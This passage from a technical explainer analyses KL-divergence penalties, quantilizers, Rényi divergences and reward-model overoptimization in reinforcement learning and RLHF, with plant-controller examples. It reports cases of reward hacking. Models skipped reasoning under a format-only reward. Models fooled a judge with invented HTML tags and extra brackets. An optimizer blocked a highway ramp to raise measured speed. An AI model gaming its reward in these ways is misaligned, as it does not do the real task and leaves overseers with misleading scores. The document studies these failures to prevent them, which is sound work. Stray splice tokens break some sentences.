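This study tested prediction, but its readers were language models, and it compared training methods rather than training with and without a penalty. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* varied the KL penalty, the sampling temperature (how randomly the model chooses tokens) and the length budget. Several setups, especially those with high temperatures, produced accurate answers after reasoning that contained nonsensical tokens. Studies of the penalty therefore have to hold temperature fixed.

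Stable training doesn't make a system predictable to people either. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a penalty coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented the training collapse that often occurred without the penalty. The paper also reports that the model sometimes left its reasoning blank and went straight to the answer, because the reward checked only the format. Scoring readability is a more direct remedy. As Sullivan and Koller note, DeepSeek found that penalizing mixed languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance.

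Readable reasoning can still mislead people about which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important a step appears with its advantage, which is the change in expected reward after the model takes that step. If a step raises the model's chance of success from 70% to 95%, its advantage is 0.25. A fluent paragraph with an advantage near zero does little to help a reader predict whether the model will succeed.

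### Tests in which people make the predictions

*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) compared two planners for an autonomous robot that visited five power sources. One chose the most efficient route, and the other chose routes whose remaining steps people could guess after seeing the first step. The second planner was designed directly for predictability and had no human behavior to copy. Participants steered a small robot by phone and had to reach the third, fourth and fifth power sources before the autonomous robot did, so they had to anticipate its route to do well.

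A limited search found no similar test with plant operators and a learned controller, and none of the plant trials described earlier included one.

Operators could take such a test on recorded runs of the reactor, without a live plant. They would pause the recording at intervals and give probabilities for the valve's position one minute and ten minutes later. Their surprise would be the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, measured in nats, the same unit as the penalty. Comparing controllers trained with different values of β would show whether lower divergence reduces that surprise. Repeating the test after a week of practice would show how much practice improves predictions of an unfamiliar controller. The comparison should include a simple rule-based controller that none of the operators had seen before, because after a week it might be the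 easiest to predict.

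## What does a limit on divergence guarantee?

A limit on KL divergence restricts how likely any event can become under the trained policy, given how likely it was under the reference. If the reference gives an event zero probability, the trained policy must do the same, but an event that is only rare under the reference can still become much more likely.

A policy with finite KL divergence from the reference never takes an action that has zero probability under the reference, because doing so would make the divergence infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event, so a 1% limit on it would allow a 1% chance of something the reference never does. They also prove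 that under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, so a flawed reward would determine where all the added probability goes.

The absolute guarantee rarely applies, because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, as does a bell curve fitted to valve settings for every setting. Engineers who want to rule out an action have to set its probability in the reference to zero themselves.

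### The bound on rare events

Let an event be any set of actions, such as all valve openings above 90%. Call its probability *p* under the reference and *q* under the trained policy. For an action in the set, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities is *q*/*p* times the ratio of their probabilities given that the event happens. Taking logarithms and averaging over the trained policy's actions splits the divergence into parts:

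$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,D_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,D_{\text{out}}$$

Here *D*_in is the divergence among actions within the set, and *D*_out is the divergence among all the others. Neither can be negative, so dropping them gives

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The left side is the divergence between records that show only whether the event happened. By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes can never raise the divergence. In the first valve example, merging "leave alone" with "open slightly" lowers the divergence from 0.44 to 0.43 nats.

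Solving the inequality for *q* gives the highest probability that each budget allows:

| KL budget | Event with *p* = 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

At 1 nat, an event that the reference produces once in a million tries can happen almost once in ten. Making the event a thousand times rarer only lowers the limit from 9.5% to 5.9%. A simpler bound, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive from the same inequality, shows why:

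$$q \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

The reference probability enters only through its logarithm, so each thousandfold reduction adds just 6.9 to the denominator. (This version is slightly looser, giving 12% instead of 9.5%.)

A policy can reach the limits in the table by raising the probabilities of all actions in the set by one factor and lowering all the others by another, which makes *D*_in and *D*_out zero. The closed form from language-model training has exactly this shape when the reward is a fixed bonus for the event and nothing else, so a reward model that mistakenly gave such a bonus would produce the worst case.

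In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) attribute the weakness to averaging, since the average log-ratio can stay small even when a few actions have very large ratios. They show that bounding the risk of rare events requires control over all the moments of the log-ratio, not just its mean.

Their main example uses 124 recorded failure times of lithium-ion batteries. Very few of the batteries failed unusually early or late, so a model fitted to the data gives little information about how likely such failures are. A plant's historian has the same limitation. Two years of decisions at one a minute come to about a million, spread over many different situations, so nobody can tell from them whether operators would do something once in a million times or once in ten million.

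### Penalty against constraint

The table assumes a fixed limit on the divergence. A penalty doesn't enforce one, because it only subtracts β from the objective for each nat of divergence, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite divergence.

If the rewards have a limited range, however, the penalty gives a different guarantee. In the closed form for the best policy, *Z* is an average of exp(*r*/β) under the reference, so it is at least exp(*r*_min/β). With *R* for the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, this gives

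$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \;\le\; e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta} = e^{R/\beta}$$

In the earlier example with three answers, the rewards ran from 1 to 6, so *R* is 5. At β = 4, no answer can become more than 3.5 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the mis-scored third answer became 3.2 times as likely. At β = 1, the limit is 148 times, and the third answer became 50 times as likely.

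At the optimum, this limits the probability of rare events much more tightly than a KL budget does. With *R*/β = 5, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference has a probability of at most 0.015% under the optimal policy. But training usually stops short of the optimum. If a partly trained policy does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, its penalty is no larger than its gain in reward, which is at most *R*. Its divergence is then at most *R*/β, or 5 nats, which allows the same event a probability of up to 41%.

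Both guarantees fail if the reward is unbounded. When the third answer's score was 60 instead of 6, a β of 4 no longer kept that answer rare. This is a practical concern when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are relatively common. Developers can restore the bound by capping the reward.

Capping is less effective for a controller that makes many decisions, because *R* must cover the total future reward. If each minute's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount for delay is 1% a minute, the total can range from 0 to 100. At β = 1 the limit on the ratio is *e*¹⁰⁰, which is too large to constrain the controller in practice. An offline controller also works from estimated values, and an extrapolated estimate can fall outside the true range unless engineers cap it too.

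Under a constraint, the optimizer maximizes reward while keeping divergence within a fixed limit. The solution has the same exponential form, with β set so that the divergence reaches the limit. As with an adaptive β, a larger scoring error then doesn't increase the divergence.

Cohen and colleagues chose to constrain divergence after trying to penalize it. In their experiment, a language model wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. With a fixed penalty per token, once training produced a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became "swamped and ignored". A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the model from learning anything. The researchers instead built a policy whose divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed a chosen number of nats, and gradually raised that number during training.

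### Adding up over a run

The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The plant's responses to each action have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the run's probabilities under the two policies. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of log-ratios, one for each decision. The divergence of the run is therefore the expected sum of the divergences of its decisions.

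Suppose the operators' valve settings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the controller opens the valve 1 point further on average with the same spread. The divergence is 1²/(2 × 2²), or 0.125 nats per decision. At one decision a minute, this adds up to 180 nats a day.

A limit of 180 nats guarantees almost nothing about the day as a whole. The optimizer can still make any event certain, including a long sequence of moves that no operator would make, if the event's probability under the reference is above *e*⁻¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁸.

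Limiting each decision to 0.125 nats helps only a little. An action that operators take once in a million decisions, or about once in two years, can still have a probability of up to 1.5% every minute, so the controller could take it about 21 times a day. If the limit applies only to the day's average, the controller can copy the operators almost all day and still take such an action with certainty 13 times, at whatever moments the value estimates favor.

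A tight limit on the whole day's divergence would give a meaningful guarantee but leave almost no room for improvement. A total of 1 nat would keep the average valve setting within about 0.07 points of the operators'.

The total divergence also depends on whether the reference takes recent history into account. A language model does, so once a conversation has taken an odd turn, the reference assigns a higher probability to more of the same. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token transcript, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student responded with empty replies. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, and later empty ones added very little.

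A budget of 20 nats averages only 0.08 nats per token over the transcript. Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversation without changing the total budget, which lowered the average per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch total divergence instead of divergence per token.

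A plant reference that depends on recent valve settings would work the same way. The first unusual setting would have a large log-ratio, but staying there would add little, so the total can be small even for a lasting change of behavior. If the reference ignores history, the total can be large even for a harmless offset.

### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an alternative called a quantilizer, by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by the proxy reward, keeps the best fraction *f*, and samples from that fraction in the same proportions as the reference. This divides the probabilities of the remaining actions by *f*, so no event can become more than 1/*f* times as likely as under the reference. With *f* = 0.1, the one-in-a-million event has a probability of at most one in 100,000.

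A quantilizer can have the same divergence as a much riskier policy. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) includes an example in which restricting a distribution to a set of probability *f* produces a KL divergence of exactly ln(1/*f*). For *f* = 0.1, this is 2.3 nats. Another policy with 2.3 nats of divergence could produce the one-in-a-million event 20% of the time, which is 20,000 times the quantilizer's limit.

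In the three-answer example, the best tenth consists of the third answer, which has a probability of 1% under the reference policy, and part of the second.

| | Probability of third answer | Average measured reward | Average if the third answer is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| KL penalty, β = 4 | 3.2% | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 49.9% | 3.76 | 0.77 |
| Quantilizer, *f* = 0.1 | 10% | 2.40 | 1.80 |

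The quantilizer does best here because the scoring error is on a rare answer. If the error had raised the second answer to the top instead, the quantilizer would give that answer every time, since the reference gives it 29% of the time. The KL penalty with β = 4 would give it 59% of the time. A factor of 1/*f* does not protect against a bad action that the reference takes with probability *f* or more.

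The limit applies equally to good rare actions. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a program that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way a person would, so its model of how people fill in the grid almost never produces a correct solution. If one sample in a million from that model is correct, a quantilizer with *f* = 0.1 solves the puzzle at most once in 100,000 tries. A program with a KL penalty could solve it every time with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the model.

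Taylor also proved a bound on harm that the proxy leaves out. If this harm is zero or more for every action, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*f* times the reference's. For example, if operators cause unmeasured wear worth an average of 0.02 units of reward per decision, a quantilizer with *f* = 0.1 causes at most 0.2 on average. Among policies that satisfy such a limit on this harm, quantilizers get the highest expected proxy reward.

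Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on assuming that hidden effects are only ever harmful. Suppose operators sometimes make a sharp move that damages a pump and sometimes make a gentle one that prevents a leak, and the reward includes neither effect. The two effects can average out to zero. If the sharp moves have a higher proxy reward, the quantilizer keeps them and drops the gentle ones, so the pump is still damaged but the leak is no longer prevented. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the operators has any guarantee.

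Carey also proves that a policy has no lower limit on its true performance if it takes even one action to which the reference gives zero probability. On a continuous scale, any single exact setting has zero probability, so the result covers methods such as TD3+BC that pick one setting by weighing reward against imitation. For a valve, it is physically implausible that 40% open would cause harm if 39.9% would not, but that reassurance comes from knowledge of the plant and not from the training method.

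Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay upright and move ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning got high proxy rewards and low true scores on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. On the hopping task, a quantilizer that copied the best 1% of runs, about 38 recordings, also clearly beat plain imitation, which copied all of them. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gives a guarantee.

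Repeated decisions also weaken quantilizers. Suppose a dangerous sequence takes six consecutive moves, and operators make each one independently 10% of the time, so they complete the sequence once in a million tries. A quantilizer with *f* = 0.1 that chooses each move separately could complete it every time, if each move ranks highest when it comes up. Ranking whole days of operation instead would restore the tenfold limit, but the quantilizer could then do no better than the operators' best days.

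Even where the limit holds, the optimizer can multiply the reference policy's existing risk. If operators make a dangerous move once in a thousand decisions, the quantilizer may make it once in a hundred.

### Rényi divergences

KL divergence limits an average of log-ratios, while a quantilizer limits the largest ratio. Rényi divergences form a family that connects the two. For an order α greater than 1 (unrelated to the α in TD3+BC), the divergence is

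$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_a \pi(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)^{1-\alpha}$$

Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio between the two policies. The divergence never falls as α rises, so a limit of 1 nat is at least as strict at a higher order. At order 2, it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence can also serve as a training penalty.

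The corresponding bound on an event, which *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) uses to limit what a data release can reveal about one person, is

$$q \le \left(e^{D_\alpha}\,p\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves the same bound. The proof first writes *q* as the average of the probability ratio under the reference policy, with actions outside the event counted as zero. Hölder's inequality then bounds this average by the product of two factors, one that depends on the divergence and one that depends on *p*.

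With a budget of 1 nat, the limits for the one-in-a-million event are:

| Order | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.001% |
| Infinite (largest ratio) | 0.0003% |

Moving from order 1 to order 2 already lowers the limit by a factor of almost 60, but at any finite order the guarantee is weaker for rarer events. *Renyi Differential Privacy* calculates that with order 10 and a budget of 0.1 nats, a probability of 50% can rise to 58.6%, a factor of less than 1.2, while a one-in-a-million event can become 4.4 times as likely. Anyone who relies on such a bound therefore has to estimate the original risk first.

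Higher orders can also show that a controller is safer than its KL divergence suggests. For two bell curves of equal width, the order-α divergence is α times the KL divergence. The controller that opens the valve 1 point further than the operators has a KL divergence of 0.125 nats, which by itself allows the one-in-a-million event a probability of up to 1.5%. Its order-10 divergence is 1.25 nats, which limits that probability to 0.0012%. This bound is tighter because the higher-order divergence depends on how evenly the controller's departure from the operators is spread. At infinite order the bound fails, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves has no maximum.

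*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* proposes training with the whole family by maximizing a score minus a multiple of the order-α divergence. Order 1 gives the closed form from RLHF, and infinite order gives a quantilizer. Intermediate orders would let rare actions become more common than a quantilizer does, while penalizing very large probability ratios more than KL divergence does.

Higher-order divergences are harder to measure from samples. A policy that takes the one-in-a-million action 0.16% of the time has an order-2 divergence of more than 1 nat, almost all of it due to that action. Most batches of 100 samples would not include the action, so the measured divergence would usually be close to zero. Developers who know the exact probability of every action in a situation can avoid this by computing the divergence directly, but they cannot do so for every possible long reply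 or day of operation.

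## What happens when a strong optimizer pursues a flawed reward?

The true outcome may improve along with the proxy reward for a while before reward hacking begins, a pattern called overoptimization. A limit on divergence from the reference policy is compatible with this pattern but doesn't show at what point the true outcome stops improving. Finding that point requires experiments in which the researchers know the true reward.

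### Proxy and gold reward models

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model picked the better reply in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

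The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the starting model fits these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, for example, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, with a gain of 1. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, beyond which the policy is worse than the model it started from. The gain on any best-of-*n* curve falls to zero at four times the divergence of the peak, compared with *e*², or about 7.4, times for reinforcement learning.

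Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to about 6 nats, then confirmed it on a run that went to 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so optimization could go further before the true reward fell. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

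### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, penalized policies got about the same gold score as unpenalized ones at the same divergence from the starting policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but this only widened the gap between the measured and the true reward.

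They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and a later experiment suggests the opposite. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models to follow instructions and stopped each run early, based on how often a judge preferred the model's answers during training. Their 3-billion-parameter model then beat the reference answers 52.8% of the time with a tuned penalty and 44.2% without one. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty improves on early stopping. Either way, developers have to choose how far to let the policy move, and outside a synthetic experiment they have no gold model for locating the peak.

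### Best-of-*n* sampling

Best-of-*n* sampling can select strongly while using little divergence. Suppose a reply's proxy score beats a fraction *u* of the reference policy's replies. To be chosen, it has to beat *n* − 1 others, so it becomes *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this ratio over the chosen replies is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is exact if no two replies tie, and ties can only lower it. Picking the best of 100 replies therefore uses at most 3.6 nats, and picking the best of 1,000 uses at most 5.9.

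Since *u* is at most 1, no reply can become more than *n* times as likely. With *n* = 100, an event that the reference policy produces once in a million tries has a probability of at most one in 10,000. A KL limit of 3.6 nats alone would allow the same event up to 31% of the time. Best-of-*n* sampling therefore limits rare events much as a quantilizer does.

Picking the best of 100 replies is close to the most efficient optimization possible when rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if such rewards have standard deviation σ, no policy within *K* nats of the reference can raise the average by more than σ√(2*K*). Picking the best of 100 replies moves the policy about 3.6 nats from the reference, where this limit is 2.7 standard deviations. The chosen reply scores about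 2.5 standard deviations above the average on the reward used to select it.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more divergence both to reach the peak and to pass it. Some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting the reward. For example, settling on one of five equally good and equally likely phrasings adds 1.6 nats, enough for an efficient optimizer to raise a normally distributed reward by up to 1.8 standard deviations.

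For this reason, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### How far can the data support optimization?

A proxy trained on few comparisons contains little information about which replies are best, so there should be a point beyond which more divergence cannot help. Aouad and colleagues prove that with *M* comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

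$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. In the most favorable case, *p* = 1, the limit from the data matches that of a budget of 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data thus raises the highest possible gain by only 37%.

Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 replies to each. When the comparisons had no random errors, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln *M* (R² between 0.97 and 0.99).

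For the smallest proxy, ln *M* without the square root fit almost as well, so the experiment supports sharply diminishing returns more strongly than it supports this exact formula. The team also selected or reweighted replies from a fixed pool rather than training a policy. Reinforcement learning, which uses divergence less efficiently, may peak elsewhere.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The ceiling of σ√(2*K*) depends on extreme rewards being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

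Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*². The new policy makes rewards above some very high threshold more likely and otherwise behaves like the reference. The table shows three ways this can raise the average reward by at least about 10. The last column gives the most the average true reward could change if the true reward is normally distributed under the reference with a standard deviation of 1.

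| Threshold *t* | Probability of a higher reward under the reference | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence | Largest change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.0013 nats | 0.05 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.00002 nats | 0.006 |

The divergence shrinks because the new probability falls a hundredfold at each step, while the logarithm of the probability ratio grows slowly. With a light tail, the ratio grows too fast for the divergence to shrink this way. If the probability of a reward above *t* were *e*⁻ᵗ, the changes in the first two rows would each require a divergence of about 10 nats.

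Raising the penalty weight β doesn't help, because a high enough threshold makes the penalty negligible at any fixed β. The normalizing constant *Z* in the closed form for the best policy becomes infinite, so no best policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The name suggests more damage than the theorem proves. The policies in the table behave almost exactly like the reference and earn about the same average true reward, so the training is wasted but not necessarily harmful. This depends on the true reward being light-tailed. If a one-in-a-million action could destroy the reactor, a policy with a tiny divergence from the reference could still have a large average loss.

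The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Under an ordinary penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, possibly along with the true reward. Under a fixed limit on divergence, they expect the true reward to end up near the reference's level, because once the exploit's score is very high, making it more extreme raises the average score more than writing better answers does. They argue for this with a simplified model but don't prove it.

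Choosing among samples has the same problem. Suppose we keep only replies that score above a cutoff, and the error in the reward is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under some further technical conditions, the average true reward of the kept replies approaches the reference policy's average as the cutoff rises. Almost every reply that passes a very high cutoff does so because of a large error. Best-of-*n* sampling with a very large *n* would have much the same problem.

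### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The reward distributions looked roughly normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, which was ambiguous.

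Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually high. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that using it just 1% of the time would give a policy a divergence of 13.35 nats from that model, while raising its average reward by only about 0.02. This is the opposite of the exploits in the theorem, which achieve large reward gains with little divergence.

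If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward provably grows without limit as β approaches zero. When both are normally distributed, any gain in the proxy divides between them in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward, so the true reward never falls as the proxy rises.

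But the true reward eventually fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so at least one of the theorem's conditions failed there. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length makes answers worse.

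Even weak dependence can undo the guarantee. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality *V* is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores quality exactly when *V* is outside the range −1 to 1. Inside that range, it adds a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 then comes from a mediocre answer with a lucky error about once in 800 tries, and from a truly excellent answer about once in a billion. Raising the bar further never brings the average quality of the selected answers above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because among the mediocre answers the best ones need the least luck.)

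The tests covered only two reward models and measured the distribution of rewards, not of errors, which nobody can observe without knowing the true reward. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a stronger optimizer might find high-scoring sequences that it missed. Capping the reward avoids the heavy-tail problem, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it can create a new flaw. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid very large losses.

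### Repairing the reward instead

If the reward is flawed, improving it may work better than constraining the policy. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 tried to improve the reward or used information about where it is reliable.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first train a reward model in the usual way. They then repeatedly select the reply that the model scores highest out of *n* and adjust the model to lower that reply's score relative to replies from the reference policy. A second term in the objective keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons, so training can lower a score only where the data leave it uncertain. This resembles conservative Q-learning, which lowers value estimates for untried plant actions.

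In summarizing Reddit posts, using the pessimistic model to select replies raised the win rate against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The team also used the model to train a policy by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. This policy moved far from the reference but generally did as well as or better than policies trained with established methods, including direct preference optimization. High divergence therefore does not necessarily mean reward hacking. However, the team's theoretical guarantee still requires the data to cover the kinds of replies that the policy gives.

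Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead keep the policy among replies that the reward model can score reliably. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data. During reinforcement learning, their method assigns the lowest possible value to any token that these data don't support. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values, however rarely the starting model used them.

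The team tested whether the proxy's scores were more reliable for supported replies. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons with supported replies but only 58.10% of those with unsupported ones, where chance is 50%. With their method, the gold score kept rising at divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to get worse. This suggests that distance from the starting model is a poor measure of whether the reward can be trusted. The method still depends on a good reward model, since it doesn't correct wrong scores for familiar replies.

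Gradient regularization, the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, uses neither a reference nor a record of familiar replies. It penalizes the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the policy toward regions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward. The reasoning is that true quality changes gradually between similar replies, so a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error. They trained models on the instruction-following task with four approaches and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the answers with reference answers:

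| Win rate | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The difference was larger on school mathematics with a language model as judge. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy instead rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization. The unregularized models' tricks for fooling the judge included extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

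Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail if a proxy gives wrong scores across a broad region, because such a region is flat. Their theory also assumes that actions are continuous, which tokens are not, and that the true reward changes smoothly. The second assumption may not hold for mathematics problems where an answer is either right or wrong.

The researchers also measured the true reward after reference resets, using a gold model to judge Reddit summaries. Resets raised the win rate for three models: from 62.2% to 78.1% for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, from 68.5% to 76.4% for a larger Pythia model, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. But the win rate for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 82.5% to 82.0%. The researchers attribute the gains to long training between resets, which lets the policy settle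 into flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate.

These experiments used language models with at most 7 billion parameters and mostly used other models in place of human judges. They are good evidence that better rewards or better-chosen restrictions can outperform a KL penalty, but weaker evidence that this will hold for much larger models.

#### A reference as a source of comparisons

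In control tasks, the reference policy may be too weak to be worth staying close to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested this on simulated traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic policy and a small grid world. In the traffic task, the proxy reward was average vehicle speed, and the optimizer learned to block a highway ramp so that slower cars couldn't merge.

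The method runs both the optimized policy and the reference, collects judgments of which run is better, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy reward. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high. The resulting policies beat the reference in all four tasks. They also did better than policies trained on the original proxy with a limit on divergence from the reference, because a limit tight enough to prevent the exploit also kept the policy close to the reference's mediocre behavior.

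The preferences were simulated using the true reward, so the study doesn't show how well human experts would do. In the insulin task, optimizing the repaired reward for longer eventually made the results worse again. A plant team could similarly compare a controller's simulated runs against recorded operation, but the method needs a simulator or another safe way to see what the flawed controller would do.

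### What changes when the optimizer is more capable?

A more capable optimizer might get more reward per nat of divergence. Methods differed in this way in the experiments, where best-of-*n* sampling reached and passed its peak at much lower divergence than reinforcement learning. If engineers set a KL limit based on an inefficient method, it could therefore be too loose for an efficient one.

It is less clear whether larger models are more efficient in this sense. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same proxy. The larger one started out better and gained less, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This is evidence that larger models don't automatically exploit a reward faster, but it covers only two sizes, both far smaller than current frontier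 models.

A system also has to diverge from the reference to outperform it. This is a theorem for normally distributed true rewards, and it holds for any optimizer. Setting σ√(2*K*) equal to the desired improvement and solving for *K* gives the least divergence required. The last column shows how likely a one-in-a-million event could become under a KL limit of that size.

| Improvement in average true reward | Least divergence | Highest probability of the rare event |
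|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 nats | 5% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2 nats | 18% |
| 3 standard deviations | 4.5 nats | 37% |
| 5 standard deviations | 12.5 nats | 92% |

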